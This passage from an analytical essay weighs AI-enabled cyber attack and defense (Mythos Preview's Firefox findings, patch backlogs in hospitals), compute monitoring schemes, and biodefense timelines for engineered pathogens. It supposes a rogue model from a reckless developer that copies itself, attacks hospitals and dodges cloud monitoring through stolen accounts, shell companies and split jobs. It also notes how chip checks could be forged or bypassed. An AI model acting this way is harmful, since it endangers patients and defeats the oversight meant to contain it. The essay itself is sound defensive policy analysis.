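Open-weight models took longer to catch up with Mythos Preview's more advanced abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was significantly weaker than the latest closed models. In tests on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which would have them match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. By the end of that period, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them in open-source software.

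Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. It is hard to give that many organizations access without also giving it to attackers. In October the company created three levels of access for vetted security teams. On a test of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards at the basic defensive level blocked 46, while those at the level for authorized simulated attacks blocked none. A hospital's staff could therefore use the model to investigate a break-in, but they would need further vetting before using it to simulate an attack by Birch's model on their own network.

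### What Firefox shows about fast defenders

The Firefox browser is the best example of a defender keeping up. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla, which makes the browser, then tried Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 more. The team had to put other work aside to make these fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* calls the experience hopeful and argues that defenders can now win decisively.

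The argument rests on how much expert work it takes to find a flaw. A browser has too many possible weak points for its makers to check them all by hand, and automated testing used to miss flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could put months of expert work into finding one such flaw, while Mozilla had to guard against all of them. If a model can find everything an expert can, neither side needs months of expert work to find these flaws. The attacker would then lose its advantage, because Mozilla could search the whole program. Mozilla says it has seen no type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

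Mozilla concludes that the flaws are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw-finding model gives the same result when both sides search hard enough. But the 271 flaws came from an initial evaluation, and finding many flaws in a first search doesn't show how many are left. Better evidence would be equally thorough searches by successively better models that found fewer and fewer new flaws. Mozilla also acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case the number of flaws might grow as fast as the ability to find them.

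In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Mozilla meets both conditions unusually well because it employs the people who write the fixes, and Firefox downloads updates automatically by default.

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows why the second condition matters. They asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to turn flaws in Firefox 147 into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed all these flaws in Firefox 148, so the attacks would have worked only on people who had not updated. The number of flaws fixed with the models' help rose about twelvefold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the number of working attacks rose about ninetyfold. The two comparisons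 involve different amounts of searching, so they don't give a reliable ratio, but they suggest that the new model improved attacks on users with old versions at least as much as it improved the search for flaws.

### When a fix never reaches the machine

The flaw-finding formula can include installation. A flaw is harmless to a hospital only if defenders have found it, fixed it and installed the fix there. Suppose the hospital eventually installs 90 percent of fixes. If Alder's model and the maintainers find and fix 90 percent of the flaws, the hospital is protected against 81 percent. If they find and fix every flaw, it is protected against 90 percent, and no improvement in Alder's model can raise that figure.

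The table gives the chance that an attacker finds at least one usable flaw among 100, again assuming that flaws are independent and equally easy to find. The last column gives that chance if installation were nearly complete.

| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Success if 90% have installed fixes | Success if 99.99% have installed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
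| 10% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 99.997% | 1% |

The hospital with 90 percent of fixes in place still has ten usable flaws on average, so its risk floor is nearly 100 percent against an attacker that finds every flaw. The risk would stay below 1 percent only if the attacker found no more than about one flaw in a thousand.

The formula may be too pessimistic about any one hospital, because missing fixes tend to be concentrated in the same hospitals. Suppose nine hospitals in ten install every fix and the tenth installs none. On average, hospitals still have 90 percent of the fixes, but a hospital chosen at random now has a 10 percent chance of being vulnerable instead of almost 100 percent. An attacker that can use any hospital will still almost certainly find one without the fixes if it tries a hundred.

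Hardening helps by making a single flaw insufficient. To take over a computer through Firefox, an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with a flaw in the barrier around that code. If each layer has five flaws and the hospital has a 90 percent chance of having fixed each one, an attacker that finds them all gets through one layer 41 percent of the time, two layers 17 percent of the time and three layers 7 percent of the time. This assumes the layers fail independently. Having fewer flaws per layer is important, because with 100 in each, the attacker would almost certainly get through all three layers.

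Finding flaws faster can leave defenders more exposed for a while. If a hospital's software receives 20 security fixes a month and the hospital takes five months to install each one, 100 published fixes are waiting to be installed at any time. If AI triples the number of fixes, the backlog grows to 300. The flaws existed before, but each published fix can show attackers where to look. The backlog shrinks only when undiscovered flaws start to run out or the hospital installs fixes faster.

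### The organizations that install late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on what it calls trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes much of that protection by making each additional attack cheap.

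Installing fixes late has done great damage before. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers, disrupted Britain's National Health Service and cost more than $4 billion worldwide, even though Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier.

The American credit bureau Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and started patching immediately. Within days it considered the job finished, but it had missed an old web application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and went unnoticed until the end of July, taking records on about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not followed that advice.

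AI could have helped Equifax by listing every program on its network and identifying those with the flaw. A better model can speed up the installation of fixes in this way. But someone still has to buy the tool, connect it to an unfamiliar collection of old systems and act on what it finds, which the organizations that most need the help are least able to do.

Others want to install a fix but can't obtain it. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, encryption software that many other products contain. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could apply it quickly. Owners of network equipment and industrial controllers had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to build and test an update. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, no update came. Hospitals depend on manufacturers in much the same way for updates to their scanners and pumps.

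### Clear signals for attackers, and few extra attacks

Dave Chismon, the NCSC official who warned in September 2026 about letting AI act on live systems, also argued that attackers can automate more easily than defenders. Martin reports that Chismon began with a maxim he credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker's program either breaks in or fails, and an automated system can use that clear result to decide what to try next. But when nothing happens, a defender can't tell whether the defense worked or nobody attacked.

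Chismon's argument applies much better to installing patches than to finding flaws. Defenders searching for flaws often get a clear signal. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because standard tools can confirm them automatically. All 112 such findings from Opus 4.6 that they sent to Mozilla were real. A maintainer can also check a patch by rerunning the original attack, though this doesn't prove that the patch has broken nothing else. Hospitals have no comparable test when they install patches, because each has its own mixture of systems and can't try every fix on an exact copy.

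The record up to September looked better for defenders than this reasoning suggests. Software makers had been releasing patches at record rates since June, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, VulnCheck likewise found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic's work.

The lack of observed attacks has several possible explanations, and only some are reassuring. Many of the flaws may be of little use to attackers. Makers may also have fixed the important ones before attackers could learn of them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. But attackers may not have needed new flaws, since stolen passwords and old weaknesses still worked. The best models were also limited to vetted partners or behind safeguards. Finally, a careful attacker using a zero-day might go unnoticed for months, as the attackers at Equifax did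 even with a known flaw. The lack of observed attacks is therefore weak evidence of what Birch's model could do with the same abilities and no safeguards.

The lull was also short. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September onward, which shows that attackers with cheap models are reaching organizations that had not installed existing fixes. Because those attacks relied on known weaknesses, they are not evidence that a wave of zero-days has begun.

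### Which targets remain easy to attack

For software like Firefox, attackers' advantage is probably temporary. One organization can search all the code with the best available model, fix the flaws it finds and send the fixes to nearly every user. A lead of a few months may be enough for the first large search. After that, Mozilla has to check new code before release, so that it removes flaws faster than its programmers add them. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect that attackers could benefit most in the short term and defenders in the long term.

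Open-source software that depends on volunteers will take longer to secure. Its maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, and comparable models have already spread well beyond Anthropic. More money, better automated testing and paid reviewers could clear the backlog, so this disadvantage need not be permanent, but the lead in 2026 was too short to remove it.

Machines that nobody updates will favor offense for as long as they stay in service. If a pump's manufacturer has closed, the hospital has no fix to install, however long the lead, and each improvement in Birch's model makes the pump easier to attack. The hospital has to disconnect the pump, restrict what can communicate with it, or replace it. The same is true of an office server that everyone has forgotten, even if a fix has been available for years.

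The offense-defense balance thus varies more between owners than between kinds of flaw. Two hospitals can run the same program, with the same model searching it for flaws, and need very different leads because one installs fixes in two days and the other in five months. Because Birch's model can attack the slower one, Alder can't judge the safety of a country's hospitals from their average time to install a fix, and may do more good by helping the slowest hospitals than by finding another thousand flaws.

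## Monitored compute: limiting what a dangerous system can run on

If some hospitals will always install fixes late, another way to protect them is to limit how many computers Birch's model can attack from. The model can copy itself in minutes, but each copy needs chips, which it can't copy. If it has chips for only seven attacks instead of seventy, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from about 50 percent to 7 percent.

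A shortage of chips would also slow any attempt by the model to train a more capable successor. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 200,000 H100s could repeat the run in ten weeks, while 20,000 would take two years.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

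Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford University's HAI institute (2026). One Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips inside AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The largest sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a data center Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, needs about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity and cost $35 billion. Outsiders can estimate the size of even a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from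 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that rivals can see AI projects as long as the best models need many thousands of chips to train, but that this could change.

When chips limit what both sides can do, the lead is partly a ratio of resources. If neither offense nor defense has an advantage and strength grows in proportion to chips (θ and *m* both 1 in the contest formula), the attacker's chance of success equals its share of the chips that the two sides use against each other. To keep the risk to 1 percent, Alder's side must hold Birch's model to 1 percent of those chips, either by adding chips of its own or by taking chips away from the model.

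### Four kinds of check

Governments could monitor chips by recording who owns them, confirming where they are, having cloud companies report on customers, and verifying what developers train. As far as the public record shows, none of these checks was in general use by late 2026.

**Chip registries.** Most of the thinking on registries and training checks goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At the time, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips. Shavit proposed counting chips at the factory and tracking each one to its final owner. A directory would link the chip's serial number to that owner and record any resale.

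A registry can reveal that somebody is amassing chips or that chips are missing. Existing records sometimes do this already. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling. But a registry doesn't show what an owner does with its chips, and the listed owner may be a front. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending servers on to China. A registry would have listed that company as the owner until an inspector checked. Chipmakers' sales records and export licenses contain some of the information a registry would, but no international registry appears to exist.

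Location verification lets a chip prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends adding such a feature to chips' built-in software to help governments stop smuggling.

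This check would catch a chip that has left the country where its owner declared it, but not Birch training a dangerous model at its registered address. Older chips may lack the feature, and anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can respond from somewhere else. A chip that stops responding may be broken, or its owner may have unplugged it. In 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. By the end of that year Nvidia had built software for these checks, but installing it was optional, and a reckless developer would presumably choose not to.

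**Reporting by cloud providers.** Of the computing power sold from 2022 through 2025, equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, around 9 million chips' worth was available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Providers could check who their customers are, report very large jobs, and shut down a model that is causing harm. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that providers have occasionally cut off customers, as Amazon did with the social network Parler in 2021.

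Monitoring cloud customers is the most useful check against Birch's model in our example, because the model runs on rented computers. The model could evade monitoring by using stolen accounts, paying through shell companies, or splitting its work among many providers so that no single job looks large. Birch could avoid it by owning its data center. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government still needs such a scheme to know how China uses American computing power. As of April 2026, US export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China.

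**Verification of training runs.** The other checks can't distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one on the same chips. In Shavit's method, software built into each chip would save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the chip's memory at random moments and record a short fingerprint of it. The developer would also keep a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask for the transcript that explains each one. The inspector would then rerun a few short stretches of training on computers that both sides trust to confirm that the transcript is genuine, and check whether the run broke any rules. The inspector would never see the developer's data.

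Inspectors would need to visit only a sample of chips. If a fraction *q* of them hold an incriminating fingerprint, the chance of finding at least one in *s* random inspections is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

so if one chip in 200 holds one, 460 inspections give a 90 percent chance of catching the developer. Shavit worked out the effort for a world with 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, which is not far from the actual stock in 2026. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere within a month of its end, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

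A serious unsolved problem with the design is that a developer might forge a transcript. Researchers have already defeated earlier methods that checked training by rerunning parts of it. No method reliably distinguishes training from other work that chips do, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Existing laws rely on developers' own reports instead. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶.

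### How large a hidden cluster could be

Smuggling gives the best evidence of how many chips can escape monitoring. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines a calculation based on chips that left legitimate supply chains with one based on sellers in China's gray market. It depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, but anything from 10 to 80 percent is plausible.

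The table compares possible hidden clusters with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The third column assumes defenders use a tenth of the other chips, since most are serving customers. The last column assumes chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Share of all chips | Share of chips in the contest | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
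|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 2 years |
| 141,000 (the alleged Supermicro diversion) | 0.7% | 7% | 3.4 months |
| 660,000 (median estimate of all smuggling) | 3.3% | 25% | 3 weeks |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 8% | 47% | 9 days |

The last two rows are very unlikely for a single developer, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers. A cluster of 660,000 chips would also need about a gigawatt of electricity, like the site at New Carlisle. At the same rate, 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center and much easier to hide. Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, so a registry that included China could find many that are hidden from the United States.

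A cluster that gains no new chips soon becomes a small part of the total. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that rate, the total will grow from 20 million to about 50 million by the end of 2026, and 660,000 will fall from 3.3 percent of it to 1.3 percent. But smugglers can keep buying. By Epoch AI's estimate, they moved three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, partly because tighter export rules made smuggling more profitable. The capacity of all new AI chips grew about 2.5-fold a year over a similar period (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

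### When the same ability needs fewer chips

The main objection to monitoring compute is that better methods keep reducing how much of it a given ability requires. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years, and a law with a fixed compute threshold stops applying to systems as dangerous as those it once covered.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year.

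| Halving time | Fall per year | Time to fall a hundredfold | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to need less than 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years | 1 year |

On the central estimate, a developer could train a model as good as Grok 4 without reaching California's threshold about a year and a half after Grok 4 came out. The computation required may have fallen faster than that. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about 1/86 of the computation. This is only one example, but even if the estimate of Grok 4's training computation is five times too high, the requirement fell 17-fold in that half year.

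The cost of training a system to a given ability falls faster than the computation required, because chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with the central estimate, this means the cost falls to a quarter each year, so a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after 3.3 years. In their clearest example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021.

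Running a model also gets cheaper over time, which weakens the argument that fewer chips mean fewer attacks. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Even at the slowest rate, chips that support seven attacks this year would support 63 next year if the savings came entirely from more efficient models.

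Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But in Shavit's scheme the number of inspections rises in inverse proportion to the size of the runs, so catching runs of 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁵ would take about 23,000 inspectors. Eventually the rules would cover home computers. Shavit rejects monitoring those because governments would have to watch what private citizens do on their own machines.

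### Whether it helps that the leaders improve too

Pilz and colleagues reply that efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability, so the developers with the most chips also advance. If everyone benefits equally from better methods, the leaders still discover each new ability first and can use it to defend everyone else.

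The leaders are also adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leaders keep up that pace for two years while Birch's hidden cluster stays the same size, their advantage in computation over Birch will grow 25-fold. Over the same period, better methods will make each unit of computation eight times as effective for everyone, so Birch will be able to train a model that would have taken eight times as many chips two years earlier.

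Whether Birch has become more or less dangerous depends on the target. On a hardened network, relative strength matters, and the reply holds. But for a hospital pump that nobody can update, only the access effect counts, and each year more developers can train a model good enough to attack it. Pilz and colleagues accept that this can happen, giving the example that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed.

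The leaders' advantage also shrinks if models stop becoming more useful beyond some level of capability. Once Alder's model finds every flaw in a program, a better model would find no more, and Birch's model can catch up. Alder can still run more copies than Birch, but extra copies don't get the fixes installed.

In these cases the leaders' head start is valuable mainly as time to prepare. The earlier conversion from ratios to months, *L* = *D* × log₂ *r*, also gives this head start if *r* is now the leader's advantage in computation and *D* is the time requirements take to halve. With *D* at 8 months, a hundredfold advantage gives 4.4 years, which would be enough to replace many old servers. In practice the head start is much shorter. By this formula, Kimi K2.5 should have matched Grok 4 after more than four years, but it took half a year. One likely reason is that the followers were better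 than xAI at using chips and could also learn from what other developers had published. Taking chips away from a reckless developer therefore delays it by less than the ratio of chips suggests. Pilz and colleagues add that the gap narrows further if the leaders put safety before new abilities, as Alder does when it spends four months checking its model.

### Open weights and cheap attacks

Monitoring training does not stop Birch from using a dangerous model whose weights are already public, because Birch does not have to train it. Shavit acknowledges that people can copy weights undetected and run the model on ordinary graphics cards, which his system deliberately does not monitor. Since open models trail closed ones by only a few months, checks on training can keep a new ability scarce for long only if they also stop developers from releasing the weights of models that have it.

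Adapting a public model or attacking with it takes far less computation than training one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. With $1 million a month, Birch's model could pay for about a thousand such attacks every month, and rules about large computing jobs would not flag a $1,000 job.

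Some specialized models need little training compute from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. That is a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Pilz and colleagues expect similar tools to be relevant to biological weapons.

Control over chips helps against attacks like these mostly after they have begun. A cloud provider that learns which account is attacking hospitals can close it within minutes, and a model with few other chips to move to can then make fewer attacks. This slows a campaign against a thousand hospitals, but doesn't help the first hospital if a single copy of the model has already broken in.

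## Engineered pathogens: where a smarter defender still has to wait

Cloud providers can slow Birch's model because each of its copies needs chips, but no company can cut off a contagious pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease), which copies itself inside the people it infects. If Birch's model helped someone release one, Alder's model might design a vaccine within hours, but most people would still wait many months for a dose.

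### Why attack looks easier in biology

In 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND identified four ways biology favors attackers over defenders, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary on Stephen Turner's blog. Pathogens spread by themselves, while people have to design, test, make and deliver each vaccine. Attacking costs much less than defending. An attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders face more than 1,500 known ones that infect humans, plus any that someone might engineer. An attacker can keep trying after repeated failures, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic. Defenders do have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, though cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that advantage.

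After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on enough vaccine against one disease for its whole population. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, estimated in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that an attack with such a disease would cost between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much.

A ratio of 1,000 to one isn't necessarily hopeless for the defender, because a large government can outspend a terrorist group by more than that, as the United States did in this case. But the vaccine protects against only one disease. Stockpiling vaccines against 1,500 pathogens at $1 billion each would cost $1.5 trillion, even if all the vaccines already existed. Those vaccines also might not work against an engineered pathogen.

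In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects much of the damage from a biological attack to happen before any response is possible. He thinks that better technology might eventually shift the balance toward defense, but that preventing attacks will have to be the main protection until then.

### An epidemic that outruns the vaccine

Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease and the number doubles every three days, with nothing to slow it. After *t* days the number of infections is

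100 × 2^(*t*/3)

which is about 100,000 after 30 days and 100 million after 60. It reaches the whole world population of 8.2 billion after about 79 days.

The international target is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a dangerous pathogen (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Britain launched this target, the 100 Days Mission, in 2021, and the G7 and G20 countries endorsed it. The record, set during the COVID-19 pandemic, is 326 days. *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, the 2026 paper, cites modeling which suggests that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths.

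The target leaves out the time it takes to recognize the pathogen and to vaccinate people. If doctors in the example recognize the disease on day 20, when it has infected about 10,000 people, a 100-day vaccine is ready on day 120. Giving everyone one dose would take about 205 more days at 40 million doses a day, roughly the fastest pace the world reached during COVID-19.

Real epidemics slow down, partly because more and more of the people an infected person meets have already had the disease. This effect alone comes too late to help much. If people met at random and nobody caught the disease twice, half the world would have caught it by day 79 and 99 percent by day 99. In reality, people mostly see the same family, friends and coworkers, so a disease soon has few new people to infect in one place and must be carried elsewhere to keep spreading.

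People also change their behavior. They stay at home, and health officials isolate patients and trace their contacts. Snyder-Beattie thinks the strength of this response depends on how deadly the disease is. SARS, which was much deadlier than COVID-19, prompted a stronger reaction, and countries contained it. He suspects that they might have contained COVID-19 too if it had killed a larger share of the people it infected. But SARS was also easier to contain because people mostly infected others after they had become visibly ill, which made it easier to isolate them in time. Because these responses slow the spread, the 79-day figure is a worst case for a disease that spreads this fast.

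### What AI can speed up

Suppose that making a vaccine involves *A* days of work that AI can speed up and *B* days that it can't. If AI does its part *s* times faster, and no two steps overlap, the vaccine takes

*A*/*s* + *B*

days. If *A* is 20 and *B* is 80, a tenfold speed-up reduces the total from 100 days to 82. A hundredfold speed-up reduces it only to about 80.

Vaccine design was already fast before current AI models. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the 326 days.

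Most of the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing. A volunteer's immune system takes weeks to respond to a vaccine, and some side effects appear only later. To show that a vaccine prevents disease, researchers usually have to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers have fallen ill. Factories need suitable equipment and trained staff, and they have to test each batch. AI can help plan a trial or find a fault on a production line, but it can't speed up a volunteer's immune response.

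AI could save more time in detection. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, without knowing what they are looking for, and AI could help pick out the sequences that look dangerous. *The four pillars*, a defense plan from Snyder-Beattie's team, sets the goal of recognizing any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, so detection has to come by the time about one person in a thousand has been infected. In the example, infections reach that level, 8 million people, on day 49. Detecting the disease on day 20 would gain another 29 days, much more than faster design could save.

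Preparation can shorten the parts of the response that AI can't. Researchers can develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, so less work remains when a new member appears. Governments can agree in advance to pay for manufacturing before final trial results arrive. Regulators can agree to speed up their review once a trusted regulator abroad has authorized a vaccine. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues found that many of the necessary capabilities already exist in health systems and armed forces, and that the main obstacles are often operational rather than technical.

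These preparations are going slowly. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission, reported in January that research funding had fallen for most pathogens and that most products in development were stuck in Phase 1, the earliest stage of human trials. Its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026) also calls treatments a critical gap. This gap is worrying because a treatment may reach patients before a vaccine does, as Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues point out.

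### Barriers that work against unknown pathogens

Masks, air filters and germicidal light can reduce the spread of a disease that nobody has identified. An epidemic grows as long as each case infects more than one other person on average. If each case would normally infect *R* others, and barriers cut transmission by a fraction *c*, each case infects *R*(1 − *c*). Growth stops when

*c* > 1 − 1/*R*

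With *R* at 6, barriers have to cut transmission by more than 83 percent. With *R* at 2, more than 50 percent is enough.

Smaller cuts also give the defender more time. The next table starts with the same 100 infections and assumes the barriers are in place from the first day. It also assumes that each case infects six others if nothing stops it. With a doubling time of three days, this implies about 7.8 days between one case and the cases it causes. The table ignores immunity and changes in behavior.

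| Cut in transmission | Others infected by each case | Doubling time | Infections on day 100 | Time to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 days | everyone | 79 days |
| 50% | 3 | 4.9 days | 140 million | 129 days |
| 67% | 2 | 7.8 days | 760,000 | 204 days |
| 75% | 1.5 | 13 days | 19,000 | 348 days |
| 80% | 1.2 | 29 days | 1,000 | over 2 years |
| 90% | 0.6 | none (it shrinks) | fewer than 1 | never |

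So barriers can be far too weak to end the epidemic and still keep nearly everyone uninfected until a vaccine is ready.

**Masks.** Snyder-Beattie's team favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. The team estimates that they let in at most about 1 percent of the particles in the air, compared with 1 to 10 percent for a disposable N95 mask. Some models also filter exhaled air. If two people both wear one of those models, about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles. These estimates cover only filtration and fit, and no trial has shown how the masks would affect an epidemic.

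The main uncertainty is how consistently people would wear the respirators. If each case infects six others and respirators block all transmission between two people who wear them, people have to wear them during 83 percent of the contacts that would spread the disease to stop the epidemic from growing. If the respirators let 1 percent of transmission through, that rises only to 84 percent. Once respirators are reasonably good, better filters therefore make little difference to the epidemic, though they matter a lot to a nurse who spends all day with patients. People take respirators off to eat and sleep, and many would not wear them around their families. Snyder-Beattie concedes that respirators collect moisture and make it hard to talk, but he expects people to put up with this if an infection is likely to kill them.

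**Clean air.** Filters and ventilation work without anyone having to remember them. If ventilation replaces the air in an office twice an hour, adding a filter that cleans the equivalent of ten roomfuls an hour gives the room six times as much clean air and cuts the concentration of airborne particles to about a sixth. The filter helps much less when two people talk face to face.

Combining different barriers reduces transmission further. If masks stop 60 percent of transmission and cleaner air stops 60 percent of what remains, 16 percent of the original transmission is left. Each case then infects 0.96 others instead of six, and the epidemic slowly shrinks.

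**Germicidal light.** Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometers. According to *Physical Defenses* by SecureBio, which helps develop the technology, lamps on walls or ceilings can quickly inactivate bacteria and viruses in the air and on surfaces without significant risk to people in the room. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a post about a research plan from the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, notes, however, that data on safety and effectiveness in real buildings were still pending. Until those data exist, air filters are the safer investment.

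Existing mask stockpiles are small. The United States has about 50 million essential workers, and its national stockpile held about 540 million N95 masks in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. At one mask per worker per day, that is less than 11 days' supply. Elastomeric respirators keep for more than ten years in storage, and a wearer can use the same filters for six months. Giving one to each of these workers would cost $2.5 billion at $50 each. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that large orders would cut the price to $10, for a total of $500 million. For comparison, he puts US spending on missile defense at about $10 billion a year.

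The plan is to protect the people who keep power stations, water plants and hospitals running while everyone else stays at home. That suits one of the three scenarios in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a lethal disease that spreads quickly from person to person. In the "silent" scenario, a disease infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. Stockpiled masks don't help then, and only routine detection and equipment that is always running can. In the "saturating" scenario, the pathogen survives and multiplies in the environment. A mask then filters only what its wearer breathes in, so people lose the added protection of others' masks and also need buildings that keep the pathogen out. Snyder-Beattie's team is less confident that its respirators would be enough in this case.

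### How much AI helps attackers and defenders

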